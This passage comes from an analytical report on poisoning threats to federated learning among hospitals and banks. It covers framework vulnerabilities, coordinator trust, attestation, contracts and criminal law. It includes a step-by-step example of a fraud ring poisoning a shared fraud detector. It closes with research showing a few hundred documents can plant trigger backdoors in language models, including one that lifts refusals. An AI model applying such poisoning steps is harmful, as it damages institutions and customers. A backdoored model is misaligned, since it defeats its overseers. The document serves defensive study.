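Five of these nine flaws involve *deserialization*, which means turning the bytes of a message back into objects a program can use. A program that does this carelessly may run code hidden in the message. Federated learning systems are especially exposed because they regularly pass large, complicated messages between organisations that don't fully trust one another.

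The problem has persisted despite NVIDIA's attempts to fix it. OSV's *GHSA-hrf3-622q-8366* (2022) and GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describe the flaws in the utilities and certificate modules. The certificate flaw was in how NVFlare transported the certificate authority's own credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2022-257* (2022) traces the August flaw to pickle, a standard Python format known to be unsafe for this purpose. According to the advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, NVIDIA's fix moved to a stricter format, on which it built FOBS. NVIDIA's documentation describes FOBS as preventing arbitrary code from running, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) records a flaw in FOBS that might allow it.

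Exploiting the FOBS flaw requires some limited access, which a member of the federation, or an intruder at one, would presumably have. MITRE does not specify whether the flaw exposes the server, the members or both, though all of them use FOBS to communicate. If it exposes the server, an attacker could go from one hacked hospital to the coordinator and take over the shared model. Estimates of one hospital's influence based on its share of the average would then be far too low.

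An attacker needs no prior access to exploit the Dashboard flaw, whose possible results include data tampering and code execution, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026). The Dashboard is a website where members register and download their startup kits. It also generates those kits, including the private keys, so an attacker who took it over might obtain several members' credentials at once. The Dashboard is optional, according to NVIDIA's *NVFLARE Dashboard UI*, and a federation that creates its kits another way wouldn't have this weakness.

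There is no sign that anyone has used these flaws against a federation. The US agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the two more serious ones by 29 April 2026, but that was only a day after NVIDIA disclosed them. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives NVIDIA's April disclosures an exploit-prediction score of about 0.25%, which is the estimated chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. A score this low makes sense for software that few organisations run, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a consortium that someone has decided to attack.

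The flaws in FATE, a framework WeBank created, matter more for privacy than for poisoning. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-25459* (2022) describes one that let attackers read sensitive information during joint training. The newer flaw is hard to exploit, but OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14621* still listed no fixed version in November 2026, more than four months after publication. According to GCVE's *GHSA-2FPX-XRC2-7QF3* (2026), FedML's vendor did not reply to a report of a flaw in the FedML server.

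Flower and OpenFL, two other widely known frameworks, appear to have no published advisories for their federated learning code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flower package* concerns an unrelated tool with the same name. A clean record is only mild evidence that software is safe, since few people may have looked for flaws. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Nvflare* lists three flaws in 2022 and none in the next three years, after which NVIDIA disclosed three more on one day. Users can also weaken a sound framework. For example, OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* describes an option that turns off encryption for connections the user already trusts.

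These records complicate Shejwalkar and colleagues' assumption that professionals maintain an institution's software. NVIDIA maintains NVFlare and issued a fix with its April disclosures. But it supplies the software "as is", so nobody is legally responsible for defects unless a member pays another company for support. Each hospital also still has to install the fix. A hospital that took 43 days to do so, the median in Verizon's data for flaws known to be under attack, would run the vulnerable version for more than a quarter of a 150-day training run.

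### Defences that trust the coordinator

Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that an insider at the app company could probably take over the server too. This is a fair warning for research on aggregation rules, because the coordinator computes the trimmed mean, and an attacker who runs the coordinator can stop trimming. Most papers assume an honest coordinator, but that doesn't make a dishonest one unlikely.

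In a federation of ten hospitals, one breach gives an attacker 10% of the clients without an insider. The remark is a stronger objection to experiments in which 20% to 50% of the institutions are hostile. One attacker is most likely to control that many through a common supplier, and in some federations, such as those that Apheris hosts, the supplier also combines the updates. In such a federation, an attacker who controls five hospitals out of ten may also be able to switch off the robust rule being tested.

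Such experiments are still useful where different companies hold these roles. In Swift's trial, for example, the firms behind the platform were not going to run the server, so tampering with the members' software would not necessarily compromise it. Similarly, an attacker who breached a company that manages computers for four of ten hospitals could control 40% of the clients without gaining access to the coordinator. Researchers who assume several hostile institutions should specify which arrangement they mean.

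Secure aggregation still requires trust in the server. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* (2024) compares the versions built into several frameworks. Flower's protocol assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, one that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages. NVFlare's version assumes the same of the server, and also assumes that the clients, who all share a secret key, are honest. Both can hide a hospital's data from the coordinator, but neither is meant to stop the coordinator from sending back a false result.

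HL7 Europe's *Threat model and attacks* sets out threat model options for FLUTE, an EU-funded federation for prostate cancer research. One option assumes that at least 80% of the parties are honest, counting both those that hold data and those that combine updates. With ten hospitals and one coordinator, that would allow for two dishonest parties. That is sensible for separate break-ins, but a compromised supplier could exceed the limit in a single step.

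In principle, a small federation can check a plain average without special hardware. If the hospitals masked their updates as Bonawitz and colleagues propose, they could safely send the masked versions to one another as well as to the coordinator. Each hospital could then add up all ten and check the coordinator's total. Downloading ten updates per round would be a small burden for a hospital. This method works only for an average, because nobody can compute a median or a trimmed mean from masked updates.

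NVFlare also supports a design with no permanent coordinator, in which a randomly chosen member combines the updates each round. This avoids relying on one outside party but gives every member a turn in the most powerful position. In a group of ten, a hacked hospital would combine the updates in 50 of 500 rounds on average, and could replace the whole model each time.

### Signed code, reproducible builds and hardware attestation

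*Signed code* carries a cryptographic signature, which shows that the software came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. This protects a hospital against tampering in transit from the vendor. It doesn't help if an attacker alters the code before the vendor signs it, as happened at SolarWinds, or gains the right to publish. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mflux-Streamlit package* describes a case from June 2026 in which someone with maintainer access to a small Python package released malicious versions alongside the clean ones. The package was unrelated to federated learning, but members can install NVFlare with the same standard Python tool.

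With *reproducible builds*, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The hospitals, or an auditor they choose, could build the client themselves and compare it with the vendor's copy. A mismatch would expose an attacker who had tampered with the vendor's build process but not with the public source. The method would not have revealed the NVFlare flaws, which were in the developers' own source code. Hospitals also cannot check one another's updates this way, because training the same model twice on the same records may give slightly different results.

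PySyft, a system for running analyses on data held elsewhere, relies on the data's owner to read and approve each piece of outside code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Syft package* reports that versions up to 0.9.5 did not check approved code for dangerous operations and ran it inside the server's own process. An owner who carelessly approved malicious code could therefore give an attacker control of the server.

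*Hardware attestation* addresses the problem of trusting the coordinator more directly. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, which even the machine's administrator can't alter. The processor measures the code when it loads and signs the result, so others can verify which program is running. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* describes a version for NVFlare, still a technical preview, in which hospitals could verify the server before sending it anything, and the server could verify the hospitals' software in the same way. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing* describes how the parties repeat these checks at intervals during the run.

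NVIDIA acknowledges that attestation will miss code changed before launch unless the designers extend the measurement all the way up to the training program, and that it can't protect against a bug or a malicious update in the approved program. A server with the FOBS flaw could therefore pass every check. *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning* notes that hospitals in typical studies may not even have the necessary hardware.

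Guo, Paverd and colleagues also object that a measurement taken at launch reveals little about what happened during training, and that trusted environments have repeatedly leaked secrets, including through *side channels* such as the timing of operations. An attacker who extracted the key for a hospital's verified connection could send any update over it and still appear genuine.

Their system, ExclaveFL, instead produces a signed record of every step. When Hospital C trains, the record contains hashes of the model it received, the records it used, the program it ran and the model it produced. The coordinator's record lists the hashes of everything it combined. An auditor checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If Hospital C swaps its trained model for a poisoned one, the hashes no longer match, and if the coordinator leaves out Hospital C, one input is missing.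 The auditor never needs to see the patients' data. The system is built on NVFlare and slowed training by less than 12%.

This would catch most of the model poisoning considered so far, whether an outsider, a member or the coordinator was responsible. But it only detects tampering, so someone must audit the records before the hospitals use the model. The full design also needs changes to the processor's firmware that only the manufacturer can make, so the researchers tested a version with slightly weaker guarantees. The auditor would miss a backdoor in an approved release, because the audit only compares each program with a list of approved ones. And because every record is authenticated with the manufacturer's keys, the hospitals would rely on another shared supplier, though probably one that is much harder to compromise than a small software company.

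ExclaveFL doesn't try to detect poisoning that happened before training began, so a hospital could prove that it ran the right program in every round even if someone had already falsified the records it trained on.

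## Contracts, liability and the dishonest member

Where technical checks fail, the law is the main deterrent to a hospital cheating its partners. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on this when they argue that poisoning a federation of institutions would require a breach of contract or a crime. The strength of their argument depends on who does the poisoning, because a contract may restrain the bank that signed it but not a hacker who breaks into that bank.

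### What the contracts contain

The most direct evidence about these contracts comes from Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), who interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025 for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. Ten worked for platform developers, seven were researchers and four came from organisations that own data. Eleven were involved with systems in production and ten with proofs of concept.

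All of them said their projects operate within established relationships under legal contracts. The contracts set out how training works, what data each member should bring, who may use the model, and the penalties for violations. A clause that forbids poisoning won't stop the server from averaging in a poisoned update. Kuo and colleagues conclude that contracts add no defence against an attack, but give members a legal means of retaliation and enough trust to go ahead with the project.

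Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator, which combined the updates and handled contracts and new members. This was usually the member that led the consortium, though platform companies sometimes shared the work. When a member coordinates, a bank may be sending its updates to a competitor's server. The contract needs to restrain the coordinator at least as firmly as the ordinary members, because the coordinator can do more damage.

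The sample has important gaps, since all four interviewees from data-owning organisations work in the United States, most of the applications were in health care or finance, and none of the 21 interviewees has a listed background in law. Kuo and colleagues asked about obstacles to adoption in general, and they report what people said about the contracts without analysing the clauses. They describe no dispute in which a member tried to enforce a contract. The study is good evidence that contracts are normal, but it doesn't show whether they would work against a member that cheated.

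### An institution, an employee and an intruder

When a poisoned update arrives from Bank C, the bank's managers may have ordered it, an employee may have sent it against the bank's wishes, or an outsider may have broken in. The legal position is very different in each case, even though the update could be identical.

| | Bank C cheats as policy | An employee acts against Bank C | An outsider breaks into Bank C |
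|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the federation's contract binds | Bank C, the culprit | Bank C, which is also a victim. The employee has only an employment contract | Bank C, which is also a victim. The intruder has signed nothing |
| Whom criminal law reaches | Possibly the bank and the managers responsible | The employee | The intruder, if the police can identify and arrest them |
| Who bears the loss | The other banks, until they recover it from Bank C | The other banks or Bank C, depending on the contract. The employee probably can't pay | The other banks or Bank C, depending on the contract |

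The contract works best when the bank itself decides to cheat, because the bank would have to pay. If an employee or an intruder is responsible, the contract mainly determines which of the victims bears the loss.

Who bears the loss from a poisoned update depends on the contract's wording. If Bank C promises that every update will come from honest training on genuine records, it is liable no matter who tampered with an update. If it promises only to take reasonable security measures, and did so, the other banks bear their own losses. The stricter promise gives Bank C a stronger reason to spend money on security, but also a reason to keep quiet if it discovers an intruder. A federation could make silence less attractive by reducing the liability of a member that reports a breach promptly.

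An employee who maintains the training program is dangerous because they already have the access that an outside intruder would spend months trying to get. A fraud group could bribe them, or they might have a grudge. Verizon's figures suggest that such people are a minority of the threat, since most breaches in both sectors involved outsiders, but few of those breaches required any knowledge of how a model is trained. Employees who can change only the records have less power, and how much less depends on how many false records an attack needs.

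### What a member could gain

Members of a federation often compete with one another. *Cooperate to Compete* (Nguyen, Huynh and Pham, 2026) gives the example of three private health-care companies that train a model to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal images. Each has too little data to build a good model alone, but they serve some of the same customers. If one contributes excellent data, it improves its rivals' models as well as its own.

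The mildest response is to hold back good data. Nguyen and colleagues built a mathematical model in which each organisation decides how much artificial training data to generate for the common effort. When competition was stronger, the organisations generated less data and their combined benefit fell. Payments between members, which compensated those that contributed more, partly reversed this. The experiments used standard sets of small images and assumed values for revenue and competition, so they illustrate the incentive but do not measure how strongly real companies respond to it.

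A member could go further and contribute nothing while still collecting the model. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes free riders who upload random or repeated numbers to look as if they had trained. If one of five equally weighted hospitals sends an update of zero, each step of training is a fifth smaller than the average of the other four, and the model learns nothing from that hospital's patients. This harms every member, but much less than a deliberate attack would.

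Real federations seem to worry about unequal contributions. According to Kuo and colleagues, the members with the least or worst data often gain the most, so collaborations tend to form among organisations of similar size. Few federations measure what each member contributes. Kuo and colleagues found one real case of this, where academic researchers estimated contributions on a system separate from the members' own network.

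The most serious possibility is that a member deliberately damages its rivals' models. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a game in which each player benefits both from having an accurate model and from its rivals having inaccurate ones.

Although every member receives the same model, a saboteur can keep an accurate copy for itself because it knows what it added and can subtract it. Suppose honest training would change a parameter by 0.10 at each of five hospitals, but one hospital reports 1.10. The average is then 0.30 instead of 0.10. The dishonest hospital knows that it exaggerated by 1.00 and that its weight is one fifth, so it subtracts 0.20 and gets the correct value, while the other four use 0.30.

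Dorner and colleagues proved that a one-round version of this game has no stable outcome in which all the players limit their manipulation. As long as players use one another's updates at all, somebody can gain by adding more noise. Over many rounds this manipulation is harder, because the other hospitals continue training from the corrupted model and their later updates change in response. Sabotage would be easiest in the final round, since nobody trains after it.

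This result assumes that a member always gains when the others do worse, which is more plausible in some businesses than in others. A bank whose rivals misjudge credit risk can lend to the good borrowers they turn away. Hospitals in different cities gain little from one another's mistakes. With a shared fraud detector, a bank could gain or lose when the others detect less fraud. Criminals might prefer to attack a bank with a weaker detector, but banks also send payments to one another, so a fraud that one misses can harm another. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a service provider could gain an advantage by making a competitor's model a few points less accurate, though they don't apply this to members of the same federation.

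A member can also harm a rival without tampering with the model. In some federations without a coordinator, members vote on whether to accept one another's updates. Abed and colleagues describe "bad-mouthing", in which dishonest members vote against a rival's valid updates to damage its reputation and push it out. All the deployments that Kuo and colleagues studied had a coordinator, so this is not yet a common problem. A coordinator that is also a competitor could do something similar by rejecting a rival's updates as suspicious.

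### When cheating pays

Whether a contract deters a member depends on the chance of a penalty as well as its size. A member that cares only about money will cheat if

$$G > p_d \times p_a \times p_e \times L ,$$

where *G* is what it gains, *L* is the penalty, $p_d$ is the chance that anyone detects the poisoning, $p_a$ is the chance that they can then attribute it to the right member, and $p_e$ is the chance that they then enforce the penalty.

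Suppose Bank C would gain $1 million by cheating and would pay $50 million if the other banks proved it. Cheating is then profitable on average if the combined chance of proof is below 1/50, or 2%. Three moderately small chances can multiply to less than that. The table uses invented chances to illustrate this.

| Federation | Detection | Attribution | Enforcement | Combined | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
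| Visible updates, similar data, quick discovery | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% | $8 million |
| The same, with secure aggregation | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% | $1 million |
| The same, with very uneven data | 20% | 40% | 50% | 4% | $2 million |
| The same, with slow discovery | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.2% | $1.6 million |
| All three problems together | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | $0.1 million |

Secure aggregation mainly weakens attribution, because a strange total from five banks could be the fault of any of them. A civil court in England or the United States usually requires proof that a particular bank was more likely than not to blame, so suspicion spread over five banks isn't enough. Some collaborations don't use this protection, however. One platform developer told Kuo and colleagues that their collaborations didn't need such privacy technologies and weren't using them.

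Because members' data differ, a dishonest hospital accused of poisoning can blame unusual patients, just as an honest children's hospital would. Abed and colleagues therefore vary the punishment with the strength of the evidence. Their system suspends a member when its updates are statistically unusual, and removes it permanently only for conduct that no honest member could produce, such as submitting an exact copy of another member's update. This is sensible because removing an honest hospital also removes its data, but a poisoner who imitates an unusual hospital risks only a suspension.

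Slow discovery makes enforcement harder. By the time the other banks realise their fraud detector is poor, Bank C may have deleted its logs and the employees involved may have left. They would also have to show how much they lost, which is difficult without an unpoisoned model for comparison.

One advantage of a small federation is that retraining the model is practical. Huang and colleagues describe a leave-one-out method, which measures a member's contribution by how much the model changes when that member's data is absent. A 13-bank federation would need 13 extra runs to retrain its model without each bank in turn. If the model improved without Bank C, that would be grounds to suspect Bank C, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, since poor data could have the same effect. The comparison would also undermine secure aggregation, because subtracting the first round's total for the other twelve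 banks from the total for all thirteen would roughly reveal Bank C's update.

The alternative is a larger penalty, which would have to exceed $500 million in the worst row of the table. A small hospital couldn't pay that, and few members would sign such a contract, especially if it made them liable for intruders and dishonest employees. Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of proportion to the interests it protects.

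Expulsion may be a better deterrent because the other members can impose it without going to court. A bank that expects the shared model to save it $5 million a year for ten years would lose a lot if it were expelled. This gives a long-running federation some protection that a one-off project lacks. The threat of expulsion won't restrain a member that is about to leave, or one that joined to do harm.

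### Fines that grow with the deviation

Dorner and colleagues suggest charging each member automatically, without proving that it cheated. The coordinator measures how far each update $\Delta_i$ is from the average update $\bar\Delta$ and charges a fine in proportion to the square of that distance. It then shares each member's fine equally among the others. With *N* members, the net fine is

$$C\lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C\lVert \Delta_j - \bar\Delta \rVert^2 ,$$

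where *C* sets how severe the fines are. In the one-round game, honesty becomes a stable outcome if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1} .$$

The minimum fine is 1/15 for five members and 1/143 for thirteen, in units that put money and model error on the same scale. Larger groups can use smaller fines because each member has less influence on the others' models. The method fails with only two members because their updates are equally far from the average, so the fines cancel out.

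If everybody is honest, the expected net fine is zero, but only as an average taken before the members know how unusual their data will be. Suppose four general hospitals each report a change of 0.1 and a children's hospital honestly reports 0.6, with *C* set at $1 million. The average is 0.2. The children's hospital pays a net $150,000 and each of the others receives $37,500. If its patients differ in the same way every round, the children's hospital will pay every round and would be wise to leave.

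Dorner and colleagues tested the fines by training a model to recognise handwriting from about 3,550 writers, three of whom took part in each round. A third of the writers added random noise to their updates. At one fairly high noise level, this raised the model's error score by 0.042, and a small fine made adding noise unprofitable. Even with fines four times as high, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average over ten runs, so they lost little because their handwriting differed. This is encouraging, but hospitals may differ more than people's handwriting does, and a group of five has a much less stable average.

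In another version, which doesn't use money, the coordinator sends a less accurate model to members whose updates look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found a weakness in this version when they tried to have a language model formalise their proofs. A member that cares only about harming the others can ignore the model it receives, so receiving a worse one doesn't punish it. The corrected theorem assumes that every member wants at least a slight improvement from the federation.

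Both versions require the coordinator to see individual updates, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. They are also a poor defence against backdoors, because the result for training over many rounds covers only random noise and the fine depends on distance from the average. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues described earlier, malicious updates were often about as close to the others as honest ones were, so the attackers would have paid roughly what an honest member pays. If the attacker were an intruder in a hospital's systems, the hospital would pay the fine.

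### Whether falsifying an update is a crime

Shejwalkar and colleagues mention criminal liability only for hacking, but a member that sends false updates may be committing a crime without hacking anyone.

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences is to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage, without authorisation, to a protected computer (text from govinfo). *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) explains that courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected, that "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program, and that this offence applies to both insiders and outsiders.

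A poisoned update fits this wording fairly well. Bank C transmits information to the coordinator's computer in order to make a program worse. The bank has permission to send updates, but the statute applies to damage caused without permission, and no federation would permit a member to cause this damage.

Other parts of the Act depend on whether somebody accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote, US appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking an agreement on how to use a system was enough. In 2021 the Supreme Court took the narrower view in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who took money to search a database he was entitled to use. After that ruling, a member that uses its own valid credentials to break the federation's rules probably hasn't committed an access offence, and the more likely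 charge is causing damage.

The charge may well fail. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) says that poisoning could plausibly violate the Act, but raises the question of when a machine-learning system counts as damaged. A model that scores 80% when it could have scored 85% still works, and it never had the higher accuracy. A backdoor is a clearer case of damage because someone has deliberately made the model give wrong answers. The paper also predicts that prosecutors will add charges of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to carry out a fraud.

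In the UK, section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

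Two English cases suggest how a court might treat a false update. In *Zezev*, the court held that recording information as coming from one person when it came from another impairs the reliability of the data. Bank C does send the poisoned update itself but misrepresents how it was produced, so the comparison is close but not exact. In *DPP v Lennon*, which concerned a flood of emails to a company, the court reasoned that a company that accepts email doesn't thereby consent to messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same logic, a coordinator that accepts updates from Bank C hasn't consented to sabotage.

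Fraud may be easier to prove than computer misuse. English law treats a false statement made dishonestly for financial gain or to cause a financial loss as fraud, even if the statement goes only to a machine. A bank that certifies poisoned updates as the result of honest training is making such a statement. The Crown Prosecution Service also tells prosecutors they may choose a charge such as fraud over computer misuse if it is likely to bring a higher sentence.

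No court seems to have ruled on a poisoned model, so the table is a reading of the statutes and not settled law.

| What the member or employee does | Breach of the federation's contract? | Computer misuse? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member holds back its best data | Only if it promised that data | Very unlikely | Possible, if it claimed to have used everything |
| The member sends fake updates to get the model for free | Almost certainly | Doubtful in the US, since it doesn't intend damage. Possible in the UK, if it was reckless | Plausible, since it gains a valuable model by deception |
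| The member sends updates designed to harm its rivals | Yes | Plausible | Plausible, if it expects to profit |
| An employee secretly alters the member's updates | Depends on what the member promised | Likely | Plausible, if the employee or an accomplice profits |

Whether an employee is guilty of unauthorised access depends a good deal on the employer's own rules. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *Allison*, in which an employee with access to certain client accounts looked up others and passed on details that were used to forge credit cards. The House of Lords held that this was unauthorised access, but said that an employee is guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. A bank that lets its data scientists change anything in the training system, with no written limits, could make them much harder to prosecute.

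Actual sentences are often well below the maximum. In one of the guidance's examples, a man broke into Facebook's computers and changed how several of its programs worked, which is about as close to tampering with a training system as any case listed. Facebook spent $200,000 responding to the breach, and the trial court sentenced him to eight months. Another offender received 21 months after his software launched 1.7 million attacks on websites and other internet addresses. Many of the offenders were in their teens or twenties, so these cases are weak evidence of how a court would sentence a bank executive. Even so, using ten years in the deterrence formula probably overstates the penalty.

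### Duties to regulators

Banks and hospitals also answer to regulators, which can penalise them for poor security even if they did nothing dishonest.

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health-privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to protect electronic patient records from improper alteration as well as disclosure. A hospital that let an intruder falsify its scans could therefore be violating the rule. Because the rule protects patient information, it is less clear whether it would apply if the intruder left the records alone and altered only the model update. Other members of the federation can't sue under HIPAA, so they would have to rely on their contract.

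The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks to their computer systems, report major incidents to their supervisors and include certain terms in contracts with technology suppliers. For suppliers that support critical or important functions, those terms include rights of inspection and audit. This could help with the risk from a shared platform by giving a bank a legal right to examine the company that runs it. But the incident reports go to the supervisor, so if the other banks want to hear promptly that Bank C has had an intruder, they should write that into the federation's contract.

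Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data, which it calls data poisoning. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

Article 15 fits federated learning poorly in two ways. It uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas in federated learning the term means tampering with updates. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a dishonest member of the federation. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. A shared credit model would therefore normally fall under Article 15, while the three banks' fraud detector probably would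 not. Many medical systems fall under the article because they are regulated medical devices.

These rules give institutions a reason to keep out intruders and supervise employees. They are less effective against an institution that itself decides to cheat, since it can have excellent security and still send false updates.

### Attackers the courts can't reach

In principle, the law covers attackers in other countries. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that English courts can try a computer misuse case if the target was in England or Wales, wherever the attacker was. An act that causes or risks serious damage to national security can carry a life sentence.

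Criminal liability is weakest against state-backed intruders, whose governments can shield them from trial. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over the theft from Bangladesh Bank, but North Korea is unlikely to hand him over. When the chance of enforcement is close to zero, harsher penalties add little deterrence. State-backed intruders are also among the most likely to stay inside a network for a whole training run. Their governments can still face sanctions or retaliation, but those depend on politics and on confidence about who carried out the attack.

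A foreign government could order a bank or company under its control to tamper with its own updates, so it might not need to break in. That member would have signed the same contract as everybody else, but it might fear its own government more than a lawsuit. A court in its home country might also refuse to enforce a judgment against it. An international federation such as Swift's should therefore consider whether it could collect a penalty from a prospective member before admitting it.

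## Poisoned records from customers, patients and staff

A bank's customers aren't bound by the federation's contracts, and they can change the bank's training data without breaking into its systems. If enough of their payments are misleading, the bank will send a poisoned update even if it is honest and its software is sound.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only this kind of poisoning on federations of institutions, and they found it harmless. Health care researchers have since concluded almost the opposite, that a few hundred poisoned records can corrupt a model no matter how much other data it is trained on. The two groups are mostly considering different attacks.

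### From a fraud ring's accounts to the shared model

Suppose a fraud ring wants to move stolen money in transfers of 900 to 950 euros to accounts less than a week old, but the detector that Banks A, B and C share stops many such transfers. The ring could try to poison the detector as follows.

1. The ring opens accounts at Bank C in the names of people it pays.
2. It sends its own money back and forth between them in transfers that match the pattern. With 50 transfers to each new account in its first week, 2,000 transfers take 40 accounts, and the same few thousand euros can go round many times.
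3. Bank C labels the payments. Suppose it marks a payment as fraud if a customer disputes it or an investigator confirms fraud within 90 days, and as legitimate otherwise. Nobody disputes these payments, because the ring owns both ends.
4. Bank C trains on them along with everything else, and its update lowers the fraud score of similar transfers.
5. The coordinator averages the three banks' updates, giving Bank C a weight of 0.1, and sends out the new model.
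6. The ring moves stolen money through matching transfers at Bank A.

The table uses invented numbers to show what the ring's payments do to the apparent risk of these transfers.

| | Matching transfers | Frauds among them | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank C, before | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Bank C, after | 2,300 | 60 | 2.6% |
| All three banks, before | 3,000 | 600 | 20% |
| All three banks, after | 5,000 | 600 | 12% |

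The ring's 2,000 payments are only 0.02% of the federation's ten million records, but they are 40% of the records that match the pattern. At Bank C the pattern now looks almost safe. Across the federation it still looks fairly risky, because Banks A and B have plenty of genuine examples. (Averaging updates isn't the same as pooling records, so these rates are only a rough guide to what the shared model would learn.)

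A rarer pattern would take fewer payments to poison. At the extreme, no honest payment has the reference "INV-7731", so the ring's payments would be the only evidence about it. The ring has to attach the reference to payments that look fraudulent, because the model would already score ordinary-looking ones as safe and learn nothing from the reference. It then has to get those payments past the bank, which may block them or close the accounts. The detector also has to use the reference as an input, which not every detector does.

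An employee could do the same with less effort. An analyst who reviews disputed payments could mark a few hundred real frauds as legitimate without opening an account, though the bank might identify the analyst from its logs. The analyst's labels would be false, but "legitimate" is arguably the right label for the ring's payments because nobody lost any money.

### The experiment with 50 institutions

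Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions that all took part in every round, with a coordinator that took a plain average of their updates. Each institution collected records from an equal number of users, who stood in for a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. A small percentage of users were malicious, and each contributed 100 times as many records as an average honest user, all with false labels. The institutions trained on everything they received, which favours the attacker.

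The researchers produced the false labels either by replacing each label according to a fixed rule or by training a stand-in model and choosing the label it rated least likely. The effect on accuracy was negligible whether they spread the malicious users evenly over the institutions or concentrated them in a few.

They attribute this to dilution. When the malicious users are spread out, honest users outnumber them at every institution. Concentrating them poisons only a minority of institutions. If each of the 50 institutions has 1,000 users, for example, and 50 of the 50,000 users are malicious, the malicious share is 0.1%, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning.

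| | One malicious user at each institution | All 50 at one institution |
|---|---|---|
| False records at an affected institution | 9% | 84% |
| Combined weight of the affected institutions, by number of records | 100% | 11% |
| Combined weight, if all institutions count equally | 100% | 2% |
| False records' share of the average, by number of records | 9% | 9% |
| False records' share, if all institutions count equally | 9% | 1.7% |

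The true labels outweigh the false ones by at least ten to one in every case. An image classifier learns to give the most likely label. If ten records label a certain kind of photograph "cat" and one labels it "lorry", the classifier will still choose "cat". To lower overall accuracy, the attacker has to outweigh the true labels on a large share of all inputs.

This protection depends on the limits the researchers chose. If 1% of users were malicious instead of 0.1%, and each still contributed 100 times the average, half of all records would be false. Dilution also works less well in a small federation. When Raggio and colleagues replaced every scan at the largest of four hospitals with noise, the model became useless to the other three. But a few customers or patients couldn't do that, and the result for ordinary users seems sound. It also agrees with the test by Bi and colleagues, in which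 flipping all the labels at one of 20 organisations hardly affected the shared models.

### Why a backdoor doesn't have to outweigh the truth

The experiment tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, but Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that false labels can plant a backdoor even where they can't lower it.

The difference comes from how many records contradict the poison. If an ordinary photograph has a false label, thousands of similar photographs have true ones. But if the photograph contains a peculiar trigger, almost no records contradict the false label, because honest records don't contain the trigger. Adding a million more honest records makes the trigger a smaller part of the data, but doesn't train the model to ignore it.

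Shejwalkar and colleagues also left *clean-label* attacks to future work. In these, the attacker supplies correctly labeled records whose contents mislead the model. The researchers point out that these attacks matter for institutions and not for phones. A phone maker can't look at the data on its users' phones, so a poisoner there has no reason to avoid false labels. A hospital can have a doctor check the labels, which gives the poisoner a reason to make them correct. The fraud ring's payments are close to this kind of attack, and the experiment with 50 institutions provides little evidence about them.

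### The claim that a few hundred records are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025 for *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They assume the attacker has a job that involves handling data but no access to the training code. Their examples include radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts, research coordinators and the employees who maintain patient records.

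The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

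The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later stage in which a model learns from example requests and answers. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

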